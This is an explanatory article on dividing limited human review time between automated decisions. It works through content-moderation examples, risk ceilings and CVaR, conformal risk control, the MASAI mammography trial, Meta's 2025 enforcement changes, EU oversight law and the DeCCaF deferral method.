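| Kind of case | Value per review | Value per minute | Minutes to review all | Minutes used | Loss prevented per hour |
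|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent extremism | 3.6 | 0.60 | 60 | 60 | 36.0 |
| Harassment | 0.84 | 0.28 | 120 | 120 | 33.6 |
| Spam | 0.19 | 0.19 | 100 | 20 | 3.8 |
| Misleading claims | 0.72 | 0.072 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers see all the extremism and harassment cases and 20 of the 100 spam cases. They prevent 73.4 of the 168 units of expected loss. An extra minute of review would go to one more spam case and prevent another 0.19 units.

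A review of a misleading claim is worth almost four times as much as a review of a spam case, but a reviewer can finish ten spam cases in the same time. The plan therefore leaves misleading claims, which cause the largest expected loss of the four categories, entirely to the software. An operator that finds this unacceptable has to add limits on the harm in individual categories.

Ranking by error probability would be a serious mistake, because reviewers would spend all 200 minutes on 20 misleading claims and prevent only 14.4 units. Ranking by severity would prevent 71.0 units, almost as many as the best plan, because it differs only in spending the last 20 minutes on two misleading claims instead of 20 spam cases.

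That near-tie depends on the numbers. If a better classifier lowered the error probability for violent extremism from 0.02 to 0.001, a review of such a case would be worth 0.001 × 200 × 0.90 = 0.18, or 0.03 a minute.

| Ranking | Loss prevented, extremism error probability 0.02 | Loss prevented, extremism error probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Value per minute | 73.4 | 48.8 |
| Value per review | 71.0 | 39.4 |
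| Severity | 71.0 | 36.8 |
| Error probability | 14.4 | 14.4 |

The best plan now spends 120 minutes on harassment and 80 on spam. A platform that ranks by severity still spends its first 60 minutes on extremism, which prevents 1.8 units of harm. Spending that hour on spam would prevent 11.4 units. A missed extremist post is as harmful as before, but reviewers checking for extremism now spend nearly all of the hour confirming correct decisions.

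If a minute of review time is valued at 0.19, extremism cases are worth reviewing only if the software is wrong on at least 0.63% of them, or about one in 158. Errors that rare are hard to count when reviewing ten cases an hour, so the platform may not know whether its error rate is that high.

Measuring value per minute instead of per review also changes a result about disputed severities. With an error probability of 0.003, doubling the severity of extremism from 200 to 400 gave it the highest value per review, at 1.08. Its value per minute is only 0.18, slightly less than spam's, so at this budget the platform would still review no extremism decisions.

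### What a larger budget buys

Repeating the calculation for other budgets gives the best possible result for each amount of reviewer time:

| Reviewer minutes per hour | Where an extra minute goes | Price of capacity | Loss prevented at the top of the range | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | Violent extremism | 0.60 | 36.0 | 132.0 |
| 60 to 180 | Harassment | 0.28 | 69.6 | 98.4 |
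| 180 to 280 | Spam | 0.19 | 88.6 | 79.4 |
| 280 to 780 | Misleading claims | 0.072 | 124.6 | 43.4 |

If a platform has 200 minutes of review time an hour, hiring one more reviewer adds 60 minutes and prevents another 11.4 units of harm. The next hire prevents only 6.7, because the spam runs out after 20 minutes of that reviewer's time. Review time beyond 780 minutes an hour prevents no further harm, because the remaining 43.4 units come from errors that reviewers see but fail to correct.

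Economists call such a curve a *Pareto frontier*. No plan on it can prevent more loss without using more time. Muric and Minton trace one for their two-threshold rule. They simulated 10,000 cases, tried 900 pairs of thresholds and repeated each run 100 times. They measured performance mainly by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that falls with both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

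When most scores lay near 0 or 1, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of about 0.93 at best. Muric and Minton also ran the procedure on scores from their own software for spotting database records that refer to the same thing, and they report an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of record pairs reviewed. But they didn't have the correct answers for those pairs, so they computed F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated. If the scores were overconfident, the curve would look just as good. They also assume that reviewers never err, whereas in the running example a quarter of the loss remains even when reviewers see every case.

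The framework's written objective counts true positives but mistakenly ignores false positives, so a system could maximise it by classifying every case as positive, with almost no review. The F1 frontiers avoid this problem because false positives lower F1. Muric and Minton also publish frontiers for recall, the share of truly positive cases that end up classified as positive, and these have the same problem.

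Muric and Minton mention weighting errors by cost but leave it out. It is easy to add for a single classifier. Let *m* again be the probability that a post breaks the rules, *a* the severity of leaving up a bad post and *b* the severity of removing a good one. A perfect reviewer prevents all the loss that the better automated decision leaves, so

*v* = min(*a* *m*, *b*(1 − *m*))

When both errors have a severity of 1, a review is worth the most at *m* = 0.5. If a review must be worth at least 0.3 to be done, people should see posts with *m* between 0.30 and 0.70. If leaving up a bad post is nine times as bad as removing a good one, the value of a review peaks at *m* = 0.10, and the same threshold gives a range from 0.033 to 0.70. Raising the threshold to 0.6 narrows that range to between 0.067 and 0.40. With equal severities, a threshold of 0.6 would end review altogether, since no review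 would be worth more than 0.5.

### A fee is not a budget

Chow's fixed penalty per deferral and a fixed budget of reviewer time select the same decisions for review only when the penalty equals the expected loss that one more review would prevent. That amount changes with the workload.

Suppose the platform permanently sets a cutoff of 0.19 per minute of review, the right level for a normal hour, and reviews every decision that meets it. Its available reviewer time stays at 200 minutes.

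| Arrivals | Price of capacity | Minutes of work that pass the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Half the normal rate | 0.072 | 140 |
| Normal | 0.19 | 280 |
| Twice the normal rate | 0.28 | 560 |

In a quiet hour, the reviewers finish early and leave a total of 60 minutes unused. They could have spent that time checking six misleading claims, which would have prevented 4.3 units of loss. In a busy hour, the cases that meet the threshold need 560 minutes of review. If reviewers take these cases in random order, they prevent about 63 units of loss. With a threshold of 0.28, they would skip the spam and prevent 94.

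Even in the normal hour, the fee lets through 80 more minutes of review than there is time for. All 100 spam cases fall exactly at the cutoff, so the platform has to choose 20 of them some other way, such as at random.

A per-review threshold, like Chow's, has another defect when some reviews take longer than others. At 0.5 units per review, misleading claims qualify for review and spam doesn't, although spam should come first. The selected reviews take 680 minutes.

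A fee for review time suits an operator that can buy more of it at a constant rate, for example from a contractor who charges by the minute and always has staff free. The budget then has no fixed size, and the price of capacity is the contractor's rate converted into units of loss. Most operators fall between this case and a fixed budget, since they can add people over months but must handle today's reviews with the staff they have.

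### Deferral under several limits

An operator may face limits besides time, such as a cap on the difference in removal rates between two groups of users. Each limit then gets its own multiplier, which measures how much the best achievable result would improve if that limit were loosened slightly.

The mathematics comes from a 1933 result in statistics by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They asked which test detects a real effect most often while keeping the rate of false alarms within a given limit. The best test compares the probability of the data if the effect is real with the probability if it is not, and declares an effect when the ratio exceeds a constant. This is the price rule with detection as the value and false alarms as the scarce resource. A generalised version, which *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) reproduces from a textbook, allows several resources at once. The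 rule is to accept a case when its value exceeds a weighted sum of the resources it uses, with a constant weight for each resource. If no weight is negative and the accepted cases use up every resource exactly, no other rule within the resource limits achieves a higher total value.

Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, extend this from a yes-or-no choice to a choice among deferral and every possible automated decision. Their rule scores each option by its expected reward minus a weighted sum of the limited quantities it uses, then picks the option with the highest score.

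Take a post that breaks the rules with probability *m*, a reviewer who judges such posts correctly with probability *h*, and a limit on the share of posts that people can review. Removing the post scores *m*, keeping it scores 1 − *m*, and deferring scores *h* − *k*, where *k* is the price of a review. The system defers when

*h* − max(*m*, 1 − *m*) > *k*

The left side is the gap between human and machine accuracy that Raghu and colleagues used to rank photographs. With *h* = 0.95 and *k* = 0.20, people review posts with *m* between 0.25 and 0.75. To account for severity, an operator would replace accuracy with expected loss and still compare the value of a review with *k*.

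If review time is the only limit, it affects only the score for deferral, so the automated decision on the remaining posts stays the same. A fairness limit changes that decision as well. If the removal rates of two groups may differ by at most a fixed amount, the threshold on *m* for removing a post moves away from 0.5, up for one group and down for the other. An operator that tunes its classifier first and then adds a deferral rule can therefore miss the best combination.

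Charusaie and Samadi also prove that finding the best rule under a review limit is NP-hard if the rule can't use chance. Such a rule has to treat identical-looking cases the same way, so each group of them becomes one large item for the knapsack. In the running example, it would have to send all 100 spam cases to review or none, so it would send none, leave 20 minutes unused and prevent 69.6 units instead of 73.4. A rule that sends each spam case to a person with a probability of 20% avoids this on average over many hours. With one limit, it is also easy to compute. The share of cases deferred can only fall as the penalty for deferring a case rises, so a computer can find the right penalty by repeatedly halving a range. With several limits, Charusaie and Samadi search through combinations of penalties, which takes much longer.

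Charusaie and Samadi show that software trained to imitate "defer" or "keep" marks on past cases can fail on new ones. They construct two populations that produce identical marks but need different rules. The right rule for each population has an expected loss of at most one-third on that population and two-thirds on the other. The marks don't record how accurate the person and the software each were, which is one reason to store estimates of *v* and *t* instead. Another is that the operator can reuse the estimates when the price changes.

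The experiments on this framework tested fairness but not review budgets. One used records of 7,214 criminal defendants, with human predictions of reoffending for 1,000 of them. The framework produced smaller disparities between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods, but it had no clear advantage in accuracy when disparity was not a concern. The other experiment predicted incomes from 1.6 million rows of US census survey data with a simulated expert, and the framework stayed within its limits on new data. The case for using it with review budgets rests on proofs, which assume good estimates of how often people and software are right.

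### A randomised trial in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening provides randomised evidence on using software to divide reviewers' time. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), although most show no cancer. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether an AI system could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The system also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or more, and the radiologists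 turned these marks on after a first look.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last row comes from the trial's final results, published in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are the closest measure of what screening missed, although some grew only after the examination. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and their ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This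 doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, but an increase of more than 18% is unlikely, and the researchers had set 20% as the most they would accept. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours.

The saving in readings comes from the allocation, but the extra cancers detected may have another cause, because the radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make readers more alert on high-risk examinations and less likely to raise false alarms on the rest. In the running example's terms, they changed the correction rate as well as the division of time. Two other findings also suggest that AI support, rather than reallocation, may explain the extra detections. *AI-STREAM*, a Korean study in which one radiologist reads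 each mammogram, found 13.8% more cancers with AI support and no reallocation of readers, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. A meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that using AI to sort examinations left cancer detection nearly unchanged, with a ratio of 1.02.

MASAI did not test severity weights. Its system sent examinations to a second reader based on the risk of cancer, regardless of the likely harm of missing it. The largest increase by grade was in grade I invasive cancers, the least aggressive, which rose from 67 to 100. Triple-negative cancers, which have a poor prognosis, rose from 6 to 16. The gain in prevented harm could be smaller or larger than 29%, depending on how much worse it is to miss a triple-negative cancer than a grade I cancer.

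Every woman's examination also had at least one human reader. The trial therefore tested how to assign second reviews. Its results don't extend to leaving a case to the software alone, as the platform in the running example does with all 50 misleading claims an hour.

The cut-off score for a second reading also stayed the same throughout, so it did not cap the total number of second readings. The system was calibrated to put about a tenth of examinations in each score band, but only 7.2% scored 10, so radiologists did about 1,500 fewer second readings than expected. That error would help a programme short of radiologists, but the opposite error could overload it.

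*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study called GEMINI, modelled how a change in the cut-off might affect reading work and missed cancers. One way of sorting examinations would have saved 44% of the reading work but missed one cancer that double reading found. A more cautious way would have saved 37% and missed none. A programme choosing between them has to decide whether saving another 7% of its radiologists' reading work is worth one missed cancer.

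## How much remaining harm a platform accepts

The best plan for 200 minutes of review still leaves 94.6 of the 168 units of expected loss, including 60 from misleading claims, which nobody reviews under this plan. The loss that remains after all reviews is the *residual loss*. An operator's *risk tolerance* is how much residual loss it will accept, overall or in one category. The calculation can include risk tolerance as a weight in the objective, a ceiling on a category's loss, or a penalty on rare, very large losses.

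### Weights and ceilings

With weights, the operator chooses the reviews that minimise

Σ *u*ₖ*R*ₖ

where *R*ₖ is the residual loss in category *k* and *u*ₖ is its weight. If the severities already include everything the operator cares about, every weight is 1. A weight of 2 on misleading claims has the same effect as doubling their severity from 3 to 6.

With a ceiling, the operator minimises the unweighted total but accepts only plans in which *R*ₖ ≤ *C*ₖ, where *C*ₖ is the most it will tolerate in that category. A ceiling can also apply to an error rate. For example, a bank might require that at most 0.1% of the payments it approves without review are fraudulent.

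Suppose the platform in the running example decides that misleading claims may cause at most 50 units of loss an hour. Reviewers then have to prevent 10 units of that loss, which takes about 139 minutes at 0.072 units a minute. Of the remaining 61 minutes, 60 go to violent extremism and prevent 36 units, and the last goes to harassment and prevents 0.3. In total, reviewers prevent 46.3 units, compared with 73.4 without the ceiling.

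The ceiling raises total residual loss by 27.1 units an hour, and most of the increase falls on people who face harassment. Residual loss from harassment rises from 14.4 to 47.7 units and loss from spam rises by 3.8, while loss from misleading claims falls by 10.

The price grows faster than the protection, because a tighter ceiling takes time from more valuable reviews:

| Ceiling on misleading claims | Minutes needed | Total loss prevented | Price of the ceiling |
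|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no effect) | 0 | 73.4 | 0 |
| 55 | 69 | 60.8 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 139 | 46.3 | 27.1 |
| 48 | 167 | 32.0 | 41.4 |
| 45.6 | 200 | 14.4 | 59.0 |

A ceiling of 50 also makes extra review time more valuable. An extra minute goes to harassment instead of spam and prevents 0.28 units of harm instead of 0.19, so one more reviewer prevents 16.8 units an hour instead of 11.4.

### When a weight and a ceiling agree

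A ceiling, like any other limit, has its own multiplier, which has the same effect as raising the category's weight above 1. At a ceiling of 50, preventing one more unit of loss from misleading claims takes 13.9 minutes of review, which would otherwise prevent 3.89 units of loss from harassment. Total loss therefore rises by 2.89 units. This is the ceiling's multiplier, and the matching weight is 1 + 2.89 = 3.89. With that weight, a minute of review is worth the same in both categories.

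For a fixed workload, the right weight can therefore reproduce the allocation under a ceiling, but only if the platform also handles the tied cases correctly. At a weight slightly below 3.89, misleading claims get only the 20 minutes that spam had, which leaves a residual loss of 58.6 units. At a weight slightly above 3.89, they get 140 minutes, which leaves 49.9 units. No weight produces a residual loss of 55 unless the platform reviews only some of the tied cases, for example by choosing them at random.

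The weight and the ceiling lead to very different allocations when the workload changes. Suppose 52 misleading claims arrive in an hour instead of 50. With a weight just above 3.89, reviewers still spend 140 minutes on them, and residual loss rises to 52.3. To keep residual loss within the ceiling of 50, reviewers must spend 172 minutes on the claims, which leaves time for fewer than five of the ten extremism cases, the most valuable ones to review. Total loss prevented is 29.1 under the ceiling, compared with 46.1 under the weight.

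An operator can soften this by setting the ceiling per case, at one unit of loss per misleading claim. The 52 claims may then cause up to 52 units of loss. Reviewers need 144 minutes for these claims and prevent 43.7 units of loss in total. A ceiling on the weekly average would similarly let quiet hours offset busy ones.

### When no plan meets the ceiling

If reviewers spent all 200 minutes on misleading claims, 45.6 units of loss would remain. A lower ceiling is *infeasible*, meaning no allocation satisfies it. A ceiling below 24 units is infeasible with any number of reviewers, because they correct only 60% of the errors in this category.

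Suppose the ceiling on remaining harm is 40. The operator can hire more reviewers, but it needs 278 minutes of review for misleading claims alone, and 458 if it also wants to review every extremism and harassment case. It can also delay or block posts, for instance by holding each doubtful post until a person has seen it, but this shifts the harm to users whose accurate posts appear late.

The platform could also change the automated decision. Suppose the software leaves all 50 posts up and 20 of them are misleading. If an automatic warning label would reduce the harm of each misleading post from 3 to 1.7, and a needless label on an accurate post causes harm of 0.1, the loss from labeling all 50 without any review is 20 × 1.7 + 30 × 0.1 = 37. The platform would meet the ceiling, and its reviewers could return to harassment cases.

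The last option is to relax the ceiling. An operator might call a ceiling infeasible when it has only decided not to pay to meet it. One way to check is to simulate combinations of software and human review to estimate how far exposure could fall, as *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) does for hate speech on Twitter.

### Rare, very large losses

Weights and ceilings on expected loss don't distinguish steady, small harms from an occasional disaster if the average loss is the same. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over only the worst periods, which at a level of 95% are the worst 5%.

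Take a bank with two review plans. Under the first it loses $10,000 to fraud every day. Under the second it loses $5,000 on 98 days out of 100 and $205,000 on the other two, an average of $9,000. The worst five days out of 100 cost $10,000 each under the first plan. Under the second they include both disasters and three ordinary days:

CVaR = (2 × $205,000 + 3 × $5,000) / 5 = $85,000

If the bank minimises average loss plus a penalty of *κ* × CVaR, it prefers the first plan once *κ* exceeds 1,000/75,000, or about 0.013. The simpler *value at risk*, the loss that the bank exceeds on at most 5% of days, is $5,000 under the second plan. It doesn't reflect the disasters, because they happen on only 2% of days.

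For calculation, CVaR at level β is the smallest value, over all amounts *z*, of

*z* + E[max(*L* − *z*, 0)] / (1 − β)

where *L* is the loss in a period and E the average over periods. With *z* = $5,000, the second plan gives 5,000 + 0.02 × 200,000 / 0.05 = $85,000 again. This form lets a computer search for the best reviews and the right *z* together.

Such a penalty can shift review toward rare, severe errors. When the error probability for violent extremism was 0.001, an hour of review prevented 1.8 units of harm on extremism cases and 11.4 on spam, so the plan that prevented the most harm on average assigned no reviewers to extremism. But if errors are independent, harm from extremism in the worst 1% of hours averages 200 units without review and 20 if reviewers see every case. A platform that caps this average at 50 units has to review at least 83% of its extremism cases, although this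 prevents less harm on average than spending the same time on spam.

The assumption that errors are independent is the weak one, since a single software fault can cause many errors at once. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025, while its mistake rate otherwise held steady. Its quarterly average would understate the error rate during that period.

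### Proving that a ceiling holds

The calculations so far assume known error rates. A real operator has a sample, and a sample with no errors doesn't prove that there are none. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* builds this into the choice of a confidence threshold. Software accepts documents at or above the threshold and people review the rest. The operator minimises a weighted sum of loss and review cost, subject to two kinds of limit:

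- for each critical group of errors, such as wrong amounts or account numbers, an upper confidence bound on the error rate must not exceed a ceiling fixed in advance;
- the share of documents sent to review must not exceed what the reviewers can handle.

A 95% upper confidence bound on an error rate exceeds the true rate in at least 95% of samples. If *n* independent cases contain no errors, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). To show with this confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator needs 2,995 cases without an error. At ten extremism cases an hour, collecting them would take twelve and a half days. Even software with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass this test only about 22% of the time.

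Bounding the error rates of several groups at once takes still more data per group, because each bound has its own chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence that all five bounds hold for five groups, the simplest method allows each bound a 1% chance of being wrong and requires 4,603 error-free cases per group. Invoices from one supplier are also likely to share errors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent documents.

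If no threshold meets every limit, the software does not qualify to work without review, and the operator is not allowed to loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors. The author, Subodh Lonkar, proposes this scheme but did not test it on any software or reviewers.

*Conformal risk control*, one of the methods on which Lonkar draws, sets a threshold with a guarantee that holds for a sample of any fixed size. The operator takes *n* past cases with known correct answers and computes the average loss *R*(θ) that each review threshold θ would have left. Let *M* be the largest possible loss on one case and α the average loss per case that the operator tolerates. It then picks the threshold with the least review that satisfies

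(*n* × *R*(θ) + *M*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Adding the extra *M* counts the next case as though it will go as badly as possible. With 999 past cases, a loss of 1 per error and a tolerance α of 2%, the threshold may leave at most 19 errors, since (19 + 1)/1,000 = 0.02. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

The method needs more past cases when errors can be more severe. If one error can cause a loss of 200 and the tolerance is 0.1 per case, the operator needs at least 1,999 past cases before any threshold can pass, even one that leaves no loss.

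The guarantee requires the past cases and the next one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A sample from last month doesn't meet this condition if scammers have since changed their methods. The loss must also never rise when more cases go to review. This condition fails if reviewers overturn too many correct decisions. The guarantee applies to the average loss over possible samples and cases, so it can hold overall while one category does much worse. An operator that wants to cap the average loss in one category has to run the procedure on that category alone, and the procedure doesn't limit how many reviews the resulting threshold will require.

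### Meta's change of tolerance in 2025

Operators rarely publish how much harm they tolerate, but in January 2025 Meta announced changes to reduce mistaken removals at the risk of missing more violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) say that the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024 and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta kept searching proactively for illegal and high-severity content but relied more on user reports for the rest. It also raised the confidence its software needed before removing content, and in some cases required several layers of review.

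A removal threshold implies a ratio of how bad a wrongful removal is to how bad a missed violation is. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, for example, would imply that this ratio had risen from 4 to 19. Meta has not published its thresholds.

Its reports do allow a partial comparison of the two kinds of error:

| Period | Wrongful removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
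|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals | 0.06% to 0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Higher, no figure given |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of Facebook removals | 0.19% to 0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Stable apart from the bug | 0.15% to 0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% of Facebook removals | 0.20% to 0.21% |

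Prevalence roughly tripled, but the threshold change explains only part of the increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to the company's efforts to reduce mistakes and says the company took steps to counter the rise. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes increases in several categories largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to world events. Prevalence stayed about the same in most other categories.

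The reduction in mistakes is also hard to interpret. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of removals that were correct, which ignores violations the company never removed. Social Media Today objects that Meta lets through content its systems could detect and presents the result as a success. If a platform makes a million removals, 150,000 of them wrong, and then halves its removals at the same precision, it makes 75,000 fewer mistakes but leaves up 425,000 violating posts it used to remove. Meta did report fewer removals across a range of policy areas.

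Relying on user reports also works only if someone acts on them. According to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026), the ADL, an advocacy group against antisemitism, reported 253 Instagram accounts and posts that it considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 19. In 20 cases, it replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. The ADL chose the items itself and has no comparable test from before Meta's policy change, so the low removal rate can't be attributed to that change. The 20 replies do, however, show that some reports reached no reviewer.

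### Legal duties to involve a person

The law sets some of these limits. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users contest moderation decisions free of charge for at least six months. These decisions include removals, restrictions, account suspensions and refusals to act on a user's notice. Platforms must decide the complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The duty has applied to the first group of very large platforms since late August 2023 and generally since 17 February 2024. It requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely and diligent way, but sets no fixed deadline or number of reviewers.

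In the model, this duty reserves reviewer time before any ranking begins. If ten complaints an hour each took a person five minutes, the platform in the running example would have 150 minutes left for everything else. It would lose 20 minutes of spam review and 30 minutes of harassment review, which together prevented 12.2 units of harm. Reviewing the complaints would make up for this only if it prevented an average of at least 1.22 units per complaint.

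Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes its aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override the output or stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to check every decision, but two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification match separately before anyone acts on it.

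These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

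Much of the software in this field falls outside Article 14. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but it exempts the detection of financial fraud and doesn't list ordinary content moderation. Whether an AI agent counts as high-risk depends on its task. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not one that writes and tests code.

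A legal minimum of human involvement also guarantees little if reviewers rarely correct errors. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Green's argument that people cannot perform the oversight such rules require, and that the rules therefore lend legitimacy to faulty software.

### One total or several ceilings

The argument for a single total is that a ceiling never reduces expected harm overall and usually increases it. The ceiling of 50 on misleading claims adds 27.1 units of harm an hour, which may fall on people whom no ceiling protects. A platform that thinks misleading claims deserve 139 minutes can test that belief against the weight the ceiling implies. That weight, 3.89, raises their severity from 3 to about 11.7, above the 8 for harassment. If the platform wouldn't defend that figure openly, the ceiling is too low.

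The argument for ceilings is that total harm doesn't show who bears it. Suppose 4 of the 40 harassment cases are in a language that few reviewers read, so each takes 12 minutes instead of 3. The victims suffer just as much, but reviewing these cases now prevents only 0.07 units of loss a minute, so the plan that prevents the most loss reviews none of them. Guaranteeing reviews for two of them would mean preventing 2.9 fewer units of loss in total, a 4% reduction. Raising the severity assigned to harassment would be a cruder remedy. It would have to rise from 8 to about 22 before the four slow cases outranked spam, and they would then take all 32 minutes that this plan gives to spam.

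Lonkar proves that for any weighted average of several quality scores, one system can score higher than another while doing worse on a critical measure. He therefore uses the average only to rank systems that stay within every ceiling.

The 2.9 units for the small language group seem easy to justify, because the harm is equally severe and only the review effort differs. The 27.1 units for misleading claims need a stronger reason, such as a legal obligation or evidence that the severity of 3 is wrong. An operator that calculates this figure for each ceiling before adopting it can at least tell whether it needs such a reason.

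## Reviewers who differ in skill and tire with workload

The price rule treats every minute of reviewer time as equally useful, whoever supplies it. But one reviewer may read a language or recognise a type of fraud that another doesn't, and the same person may miss more errors after a hundred cases than after ten. The correction rate *c*, and therefore the value of a review, then depends on who reviews the case and how much they have already done. The operator has to decide who should review a case as well as whether to have it reviewed.

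### Matching cases to reviewers

Let *v*ᵢⱼ be the value of a review of case *i* by reviewer *j*, *t*ᵢⱼ the minutes it takes, and *B*ⱼ the minutes that reviewer *j* has. With *x*ᵢⱼ equal to 1 if *j* reviews *i* and 0 otherwise, the operator should

maximise Σ *v*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ *t*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *B*ⱼ for each reviewer and Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for each case

With one reviewer, this is the knapsack problem again. If every review takes one slot, it is the *assignment problem*, which computers solve exactly and quickly even for thousands of cases.

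Suppose two reviewers have one slot each, and their reviews would prevent these amounts of loss:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 10 | 8 |
| Reviewer B | 9 | 2 |

If A reviews case 1, the case A does best, and B reviews case 2, they prevent 12 units of loss. If they swap cases, they prevent 17. A outperforms B by only one unit on case 1 but by six on case 2, so A's slot is better used on case 2.

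Prices still work if each reviewer has their own. A case goes to the reviewer with the highest *v*ᵢⱼ − *w*ⱼ*t*ᵢⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is the price of that reviewer's time. If the price is 5 for A's slot and 2 for B's, case 1 scores 5 with A and 7 with B, while case 2 scores 3 with A and 0 with B, so case 1 correctly goes to B and case 2 to A.

The most skilled reviewer therefore shouldn't automatically get the most severe cases. Suppose two of the platform's reviewers have an hour each. A corrects 90% of errors in both violent extremism and harassment cases. B corrects 85% in extremism cases but only 50% in harassment cases, because B misses the slang. If A takes the 10 extremism cases and B takes 20 harassment cases, they prevent 36 + 12 = 48 units of loss. If they swap, they prevent 34 + 21.6 = 55.6 units.

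### Learning who is good at what

The operator needs an estimate of *v*ᵢⱼ for every pair of case and reviewer. Most methods for deferring to several people learn this from every person's opinion on every training case. A bank with nine analysts would have to pay for nine reviews of each alert, whereas its records normally contain one. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, present a method that needs only that one opinion. They work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and call the method DeCCaF, for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework". It has four steps:

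1. Train a classifier on past cases to estimate the probability *m* that a case is fraudulent.
2. Train a single further model for the whole team. It takes the details of a case and the identity of an analyst, and estimates the probability that this analyst would judge the case correctly.
3. In both steps, multiply each training case's contribution by the cost of an error on it. A fraudulent case has a weight of 1 and a genuine one a weight of λ, the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative.
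4. For each batch, such as a day's alerts, pass these estimates to a solver along with the number of cases that each analyst can take.

A single model for the team can use other analysts' decisions to make predictions about analysts with few past decisions, since people tend to find the same cases difficult. The weights in step 3 shift the software's own decisions. With λ = 0.057, a missed fraud is as bad as about 17.5 false alarms, and the classifier rejects an application once its chance of fraud exceeds 5.4%.

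In the last step, each case can be accepted automatically, rejected automatically, or sent to one of the analysts. The solver chooses the options that maximise the sum of the estimated probabilities of a correct decision, within each analyst's capacity. The formula in Alves and colleagues' paper has "arg min" where their text calls for a maximum, so implementing it as printed would favour the options most likely to be wrong.

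They use a general constraint solver and stop it after 60 seconds, because proving that a solution is optimal can take a very long time. That seems unnecessary for the problem as they state it. Its limits are set in cases rather than minutes, so ordinary linear programming would solve it exactly. A constraint solver becomes useful once the operator adds more complicated rules.

The printed formula has a more serious problem when the stakes differ between cases. After the reweighting, each case's estimate is the share of the loss at stake that a decision avoids, and the formula adds these shares as though every case had the same amount at stake. In units of one missed fraud, the amount at stake is *m* + λ(1 − *m*), or 0.53 for an alert with a 50% chance of fraud and 0.10 for one with a 5% chance. Suppose an analyst would raise the share avoided by 0.2 on the riskier alert and by 0.3 on the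 other. The formula assigns the analyst the less risky alert, where review prevents 0.03 units of loss, when reviewing the riskier one would prevent 0.11. Multiplying each estimate by the amount at stake before the solver runs would fix this.

The method uses capacities only in its last step, so the bank can change them without retraining anything when an analyst falls ill. Alves and colleagues also advise against training the classifier and the deferral rule together, as some methods do. A classifier trained jointly learns little about the cases that usually go to people, so it performs badly on them when those people are away.

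### What the tests of DeCCaF found

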